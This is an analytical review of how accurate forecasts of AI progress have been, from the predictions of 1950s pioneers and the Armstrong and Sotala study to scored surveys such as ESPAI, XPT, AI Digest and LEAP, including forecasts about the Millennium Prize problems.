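Writers often date Simon's line to 1965, when it reappeared in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. That reading seems generous, because Simon's moderate forecast about jobs doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. People would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines outdid them at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one.

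I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges and revising them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 his guess was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date had moved about fifteen years later in eleven years, and his last range has also passed.

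The 1970 quotation comes from an article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach never saw a demonstration and that many of the article's direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser adds that Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have said something similar, but his 1967 prediction is a better example of his optimism because he wrote it himself.

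Moravec estimated how many operations a second it would take to match the human brain, then extended the trend in falling computing prices to find the year when that much computing power would be affordable. Supercomputers passed his figure of about ten trillion operations a second by 2002, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), discussed in more detail below, objects that such arguments are valid only if human-level AI needs no new ideas, an assumption that forecasters often leave out.

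In the same essay, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year deadline has passed, but 2030 is still four years away, so whether his prediction has failed depends on which deadline is used.

Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, have a bet on Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test. In the test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models can already pass short versions, but the bet requires two-hour interviews with a panel of judges, so Kapor hasn't lost yet.

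### Sceptics' mistakes

Sceptics have made mistakes too, and the best known involves the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) checked the 1957 predictions two years before they fell due and found little progress. A chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A leading scientist had praised a computer's geometry proof as new, though it dated from about 300 AD. Dreyfus concluded that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

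In 1967 Dreyfus accepted a challenge to play MacHack VI, an MIT chess program, and lost. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, wrote that the machine had won "effortlessly". Simon, who watched, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", according to *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com. The program drew one game and lost four in an early tournament, which gave it a provisional rating of 1239. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* puts its 1967 rating at 1400, the level of a good high-school player.

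Dreyfus's remark was about the programs of the day and gave no date, although people often describe the game as refuting a forecast. His bolder claim was that some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing model. Papert objected that Dreyfus treated chess as a yes-or-no question when computers could plainly play it to some degree, and that he judged all digital computers by the small ones of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

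Papert turned out to be right about chess. Ordinary digital computers now beat every human player, and Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the early chess programs. But Muehlhauser also found that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The systems that later learned to translate and recognise images work very differently from the programs Dreyfus attacked, although they still run on digital computers.

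A 1960 article by Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, contains one forecast that was too pessimistic and one that was too optimistic. He recalled that three years earlier most people had thought no such machine would exist by 1960. He then wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within another three years. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that this second prediction had failed.

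Some sceptics got their dates right. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. He lost later versions of the bet, which extended the deadline.

### A study of 95 predictions

Famous predictions can't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general, because people remember them for being striking. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Wang and Potter searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

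Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, so "2020 to 2035" became 2027. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If a forecaster gave a date only for something slightly weaker or much stronger than human-level AI, he used that date without adjusting it. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, since they can mean a deadline or a best guess.

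Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they examined them. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats often and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive is predicting a single event and may wait decades to learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", hard work whose length people can estimate fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. They cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and then unsolved problem in mathematics, as one whose solution nobody could date. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI, but the example still supports their point, because hardly anyone in 2012 would have predicted that year or that method.

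The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about why. One, called the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

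The other theory is that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, which is soon enough to matter but too late for anyone to hold them to it. It fit the data better than the first theory. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence. They thought the similarity between the two groups was more damaging because it suggested that AI experts knew no more about the date than anyone else.

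That similarity came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of its options. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

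Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but kept the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting dates. Wide disagreement, many failed predictions and psychological research still support that conclusion, because they don't depend on the faulty column. AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by the work they did, and Armstrong calculated how far in the future each group predicted AI would arrive. In this table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

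| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they no longer look alike. A cluster of predictions at 10 to 25 years also does not prove bias, since someone who said in 2010 that AI was 20 years away may turn out to be right. The pattern is suspicious only if people keep giving the same number as the decades pass.

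AI Impacts tested this on a cleaner version of the data, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The group removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. Later forecasters put AI about as far ahead as earlier ones had (the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13). This fits the joke that AI is always 20 years away, but the test is weak because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other.

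The six oldest predictions, all from before 1980, gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The data again did not support the theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. If they did, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

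Cleaning the data cannot make the sample representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews that Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the predictions also moved in some of the same circles, and a search among machine learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

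AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) is less critical of AI predictions than the original study. It argues that individual dates must often be wrong by decades, since they differ by up to a century, but that the distribution as a whole may still be fairly informative. It also suggests that the dates tend to be too early.

### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser found excessive optimism about AI from about 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the medium term. The collection contains only three individual predictions of it between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. This record differs from the usual account, in which AI researchers have promised human-level machines in 20 years ever since the 1950s.

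A second boom came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. Senior researchers warned against hype while the money was still coming in. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion for a collapse they hoped to prevent.

Some leading scientists were cautious even in the early years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected remarkable advances in problem-solving programs over the next ten or twenty years, but he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Most early papers gave no date for human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than optimists to write down their views.

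The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Michie (1973) published the results as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, and Muehlhauser gives the percentages from a clearer table of the same data. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. In the *Life* article two years before the poll, Darrach reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers.

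*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer was 50 years, while most later surveys gave 30 to 40. On this evidence, computer scientists in 1972 were no more optimistic than their successors. But respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought 35 years may have chosen 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article gives few details of the method and doesn't make clear whether he ran the poll. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts and offered the answers only as samples of opinion.

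The respondents who said 20 years in 1972 were badly wrong, and the date implied by the middle answer, 50 years, passed in 2022. But if human-level AI arrives by the early 2030s, that middle answer will have been off by about ten years over a span of sixty, which is far more accurate than any of the famous predictions from the same period.

### How optimists come to dominate the record

Published dates for human-level AI can be too early on average even if every forecaster is honest. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, gives a simple example. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to. The median of all ten predictions is 2050, but a reader who collects the published dates finds only the five earliest,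 whose median is about 25 years earlier, in the 2020s.

Published predictions also skew toward early dates because people who think AI is close have more reason to write about it than people who think it is a century off, and publishers prefer alarming books to reassuring ones. The people who collect predictions can add to this bias. The MIRI data, for example, counted Kurzweil's side of the Turing test bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

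Surveys are less biased toward exciting predictions than public statements are, because people with nothing exciting to say still answer them. AI Impacts therefore compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave later median dates, and the group estimates that this bias makes the median date in public statements too early by less than a decade.

Who enters the field may have a larger effect. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this is even more true of those who choose to work on AGI. Among predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers had a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both fields who weren't futurists. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap between the two groups of researchers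 is about five years among the most optimistic and at least sixty among the least optimistic.

AI Impacts concluded that the predictions, taken together, were probably too early by something like decades. But it conceded that its data couldn't rule out that the people who work most closely on a problem give earlier dates because they know more about it. Later events have made it look riskier to correct the predictions by adding decades. In 2015, that correction would have moved the AGI researchers' date from 2033 into the 2050s, but several of the central forecasts published since then fall in the 2030s.

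### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders gain more than professors do from predicting an early date. Investors are more willing to fund a product that will transform the economy in two years than one that might do so in thirty, and good engineers want to work where that transformation is about to happen. If this incentive drives the forecasts, we would expect leaders to predict dates that are too early, and to do so again after those dates pass.

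The most frequently cited prediction came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an online compilation, counts both as misses and cites later estimates of around 25–30% at major companies. Those estimates are weak evidence because Google and Microsoft had given similar figures in April 2025, near the start of the period. Still, there is no sign that AI was writing close to 90% of the world's code by September.

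In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, although his original statement had not been limited to those companies. Outsiders can't easily check the narrower claim, and the share of code attributed to AI depends on what people count. An engineer may accept a hundred lines from an AI system, delete half and rewrite the rest, and companies have no common rule for recording that.

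By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. The prediction that it would write 90% of code is best described as wrong for the industry on the stated date, disputed for Anthropic, and right that AI's share would grow. It was also much closer than the predictions of 1957. Computer chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, while Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, found that developments company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

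Elon Musk's dates for general AI fit the incentive explanation better. In 2020 he said AI would be "vastly smarter" than people within five years, and in 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025 AI systems beat most people on many written tests but still couldn't do many ordinary jobs, so both predictions failed on any reading of "smarter" that covers most mental work. In January 2026 Musk moved the date again, to the end of that year or 2027 at the latest. He never said what test would show whether he was right, so he can still dispute the outcome.

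Keenable lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people, and Musk made six of them, four about self-driving cars. The compilers count only two of the 44 as too pessimistic: Dreyfus on chess, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020. This imbalance is weaker evidence of hype than it looks, because the list includes only missed predictions and so can't show how often leaders are wrong. Sceptics also seldom give deadlines, which keeps most of their mistakes off the list. The grading is uneven too. Levy's lost bets were also too pessimistic, so the count of two is too low, and the compilers count a forecast by Shane Legg of Google DeepMind as a miss because the early end of its range has passed.

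The incentive argument is better tested on people who don't have the incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and became a public critic of the leading laboratories, yet in 2025 his median date for strong AGI was 2030, as early as many company leaders' dates. His case shows that early dates don't depend on having something to sell. People with no stake in AI companies can have other reasons to give early dates, since a near deadline makes a warning more urgent. Kokotajlo had also chosen to work on AI, so his case doesn't rule out the possibility that the field attracts optimists.

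If a forecaster is trying to raise money, that is a reason to give the forecast less weight and look at other evidence, but not to conclude that the true date must be later. Suppose the other evidence gives a 30% chance that AI will write most of a company's code within a year. If the chief executive would predict this whether or not it was going to happen, the prediction adds no information, and the chance stays at 30%. If the executive would predict it 90% of the time when it was going to happen and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%. It would fall below 30% only if the executive were more likely to make the prediction when it was false.

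## How scored forecasts since 2016 turned out

Forecasts from surveys and tournaments are easier to score than public statements. Since 2016, several groups have asked large numbers of people to forecast AI progress by specific dates, and researchers have scored the answers. The 2016 forecasts held up reasonably well. Most forecasts made since 2021 underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the largest errors were in mathematics.

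### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

Besides HLMI, the first ESPAI asked AI researchers about 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, they gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore compared the results with the researchers' expectations for 5.5 years. They had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were.

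A forecaster can get the total right and still pick the wrong tasks, which is why Levermore also calculated a Brier score. The method moved each forecast to the nearest stated probability, usually by rounding down. That left 24 tasks at 10%, of which six happened, and seven at 50%, of which three happened. The researchers gave a 90% chance only to winning the World Series of Poker, which also happened. The average score was therefore:

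(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

The researchers did only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Someone who knew that AI would achieve ten of the tasks, but not which ten, could have scored about the same by saying 31% for every task. Levermore's rounding is a little unfair to the researchers, though. They gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten, which implies perhaps 25% at 5.5 years, but Levermore scored the forecast as 10%.

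The forecast dates showed no clear bias toward early or late. The score worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore made every date 1.5 times later, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times earlier. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, although Levermore tried only one shuffle.

AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The six tasks that AI achieved despite a 10% forecast included writing Python code, transcribing speech and generating video from a photograph. Levermore judged that AI had not yet managed four tasks given even odds: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of ten years and so fell due in 2026, which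 would give a new scoring far more evidence.

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the respondents' median date was still in the future for some tasks that AI systems had already done. The respondents had published at machine learning conferences, but a specialist in computer vision may know little more about text generation than an attentive outsider.

### Steinhardt's contest and the XPT

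In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the prediction platform Hypermind to forecast AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best AI system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025. On MMLU, the broad exam of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1% in 2022, and the result was 67.5%.

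The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures. It was also the benchmark most closely related to safety. A single test is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every property of AI systems improves faster than people expect.

A later review in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts, and urged them to put forecasts for the next two years on record. The XPT had already collected some forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

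| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four unlikely results count less against the forecasters than four independent misses would, because a model that reasons better will do better on all of these tests. If the results were independent, the experts' figures would imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening. If they depended entirely on one another, the chance could be as high as 8.6%, the figure for the least likely result. For superforecasters the same ceiling is 2.3%. The experts may therefore have had bad luck with one general surprise, but that explanation is less plausible for the superforecasters.

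Forecasters in the XPT underestimated AI progress, but both groups expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance much faster than they did. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The XPT therefore gives no general reason to prefer either group.

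Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur, which favours simple methods. Assuming no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

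The organisers hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose views on existential risk to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who worry about AI catastrophe nor people who dismiss it can cite the XPT to show that they are better forecasters. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

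### One-year forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely have done much better over shorter periods. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 people answered. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
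| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals that of human experts. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the actual results, while on the other three some forecasts were too high and others too low. The close match on RE-Bench involves some luck, because testers ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. The FrontierMath forecast was also easier than it looks in the table. OpenAI announced a 24% score for its o3 model around the time of the survey, and AI Digest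 added it to the reference figures some weeks after the survey opened, so anyone who answered after that was forecasting a rise from 24% rather than 2%.

Epoch AI read the respondents' written reasons to find out why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not look at how fast scores were already rising. Others expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests attracts scrutiny. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. The arguments behind them seem sound, since laboratories were training hard for the test and scores usually climb quickly towards the maximum.

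These respondents were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the ESPAI median. On the one-year benchmark questions, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Accuracy likewise did not differ by view of risk in the XPT.

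The same people were less reliable outside the benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. Both happened. But they gave only a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many had argued that a model would struggle to devise a truly new threat. A model could also meet OpenAI's rule by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and the forecasters underestimated how likely that was. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, and they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

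### LEAP on harder tests

LEAP's panel includes far more senior people than the AI Digest survey, but its members have underestimated AI on the hardest tests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes joining the panel in August 2025 and forecasting FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists expected lower scores. AI systems reached 40% on the benchmark by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only about 23% of LEAP's experts had expected it to be saturated by the end of 2030.

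The AI Digest respondents forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. Several months later, LEAP's better-credentialed panel gave lower figures for a date one year further out. This suggests that following the latest models closely helps on questions of this kind, perhaps more than seniority does, though one benchmark isn't enough to conclude that enthusiasts forecast better in general.

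In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. However, the hard set then had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. Scores from different sets are hard to compare because the problems change from quarter to quarter, but both scores are well above the forecast for 2026.

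The panel did better on METR's time horizon, where it had a clear recent trend to work from. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, roughly double the 1.5 hours that METR had measured when the survey opened. Todd had forecast six hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. This put the year's record above the public's median and within 24 minutes of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

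LEAP respondents also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, about a working day. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters were closer to the pace of progress in 2026 than the experts were, whereas the experts had been closer on the XPT's benchmarks.

### The Millennium Prize problems

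In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts about the seven Millennium Prize Problems, math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 10% to 50%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

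OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about how fluids flow, came roughly a year after the survey closed and allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists it among the long-standing problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI. By late November the list also included a version without such a force and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. Experts who had thought such a result would probably not come before 2030 saw two of the six remaining problems solved within fifteen months.

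Because LEAP collected written reasons, we can see which arguments failed. Many people with high forecasts relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. People with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or treated it as corporate promotion. Hassabis was right about which problem would be solved and only a few months off on the timing, though a rival company published the solution. One sceptical expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

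Much of the disagreement was about how much progress on easier mathematics showed about harder mathematics. Optimists pointed to olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores. Sceptics replied that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a career. They were right about the difference in difficulty, but it delayed a solution for much less time than they expected. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, made the same mistake and also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

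Other sceptics thought that language models could not produce original mathematics at all, or that it would take an entirely new kind of AI system. One wrote that models could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that a top mathematician would find very easy. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to more than a hundred further problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called the solutions to two unrelated problems deeply creative, and recognised in both a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. If that case is typical, the sceptics were partly right that models build on known techniques, but they underestimated what models could do with them.

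The argument about new systems has also held up poorly. Optimists had predicted that improved language models would be enough, especially alongside software that checks proofs. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that leading language models became able to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

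Many sceptics also started from the historical rate of one solution in the 25 years since the Clay Institute announced the prizes. That rate was a poor guide, though starting from one is sensible when nothing important has changed, because it described human mathematicians and the question was about AI systems, whose abilities were rising quickly.

One sceptical argument has held up, and it concerns the Clay Institute's rules rather than mathematics. A solution counts for LEAP only when the institute accepts it, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took over seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that these requirements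 almost ruled out 2027. Mayland gave 2% for that year, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

A solution published in September 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". An expert who gave 10% because AI seemed hopeless at mathematics will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. The most optimistic tenth of experts, who gave about 45% or more, will score 0.20 or worse, even though they foresaw events much better. If the Clay Institute accepts a solution by 2030, the later question will be fairer, and the median expert will score 0.64 and Mayland 0.36.

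The experts may also have given low numbers as much because of the rules as because of the mathematics. A December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) is a cleaner test because respondents were judging AI's ability. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, roughly thirty years away. AI did it less than two years after the survey.

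Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a long wait, though their question was stricter. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. An older Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. In November 2025, forecasters put the chance at 38%. That is the best of these forecasts, but it only covers whether AI would solve the problem before people did and gives no date.

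| Asked | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | AI proves and generates top theorems | 10% by 2026, 50% by 2066 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | Experts (LEAP) | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem, and the Clay Institute accepts it | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
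| June 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | AI alone solves a Millennium problem, and a journal publishes it | 50% by December 2035 |

The 2016 forecast was, in a sense, the least wrong, since it gave the event a 10% chance for 2026. Hardly anyone forecast the event outright. Todd names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who did, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

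### Which forecasters did best

Todd compared the main groups over the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and most company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The XPT results support the first part of that ranking. The LEAP results support it less, because experts and superforecasters gave almost identical odds on the Millennium problems, and superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts did for eight-hour tasks.

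The AI 2027 scenario is the clearest example of a detailed forecast that expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change expected to take a year would take about a year and a half. That figure averages the predictions by category, while counting every prediction equally gave 75%. They were grading their own work, but they preferred the less flattering method. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%. An error of a quarter or a third in the pace is small compared with the ESPAI respondents' error on mathematics, and Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

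Todd's ranking has weaknesses as a general verdict. One person chose the questions, and Todd had also forecast many of them. They lean heavily towards test scores and revenue, where AI moved fastest. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and fast progress supports that view, although the review openly reports Todd's own misses. It also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Including more questions about output and employment would make the cautious groups look better.

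The questions are also related, so a dozen misses may come from only two or three separate mistakes. Eighteen months is also a short test. In 2016, researchers predicted progress on code too late and progress on robotics too early, and over six and a half years these errors roughly cancelled out.

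## How the definition and the wording of a question move the date

Unlike a benchmark score, which is easy to check, human-level AI has no agreed test, and forecasts of its date depend heavily on how the question describes it. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but when the question was about every job, the date was 2116.

### Tasks and occupations

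Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents about HLMI, which requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about full automation of labour, the point when "all occupations are fully automatable" by the same standard. They told both groups to ignore adoption.

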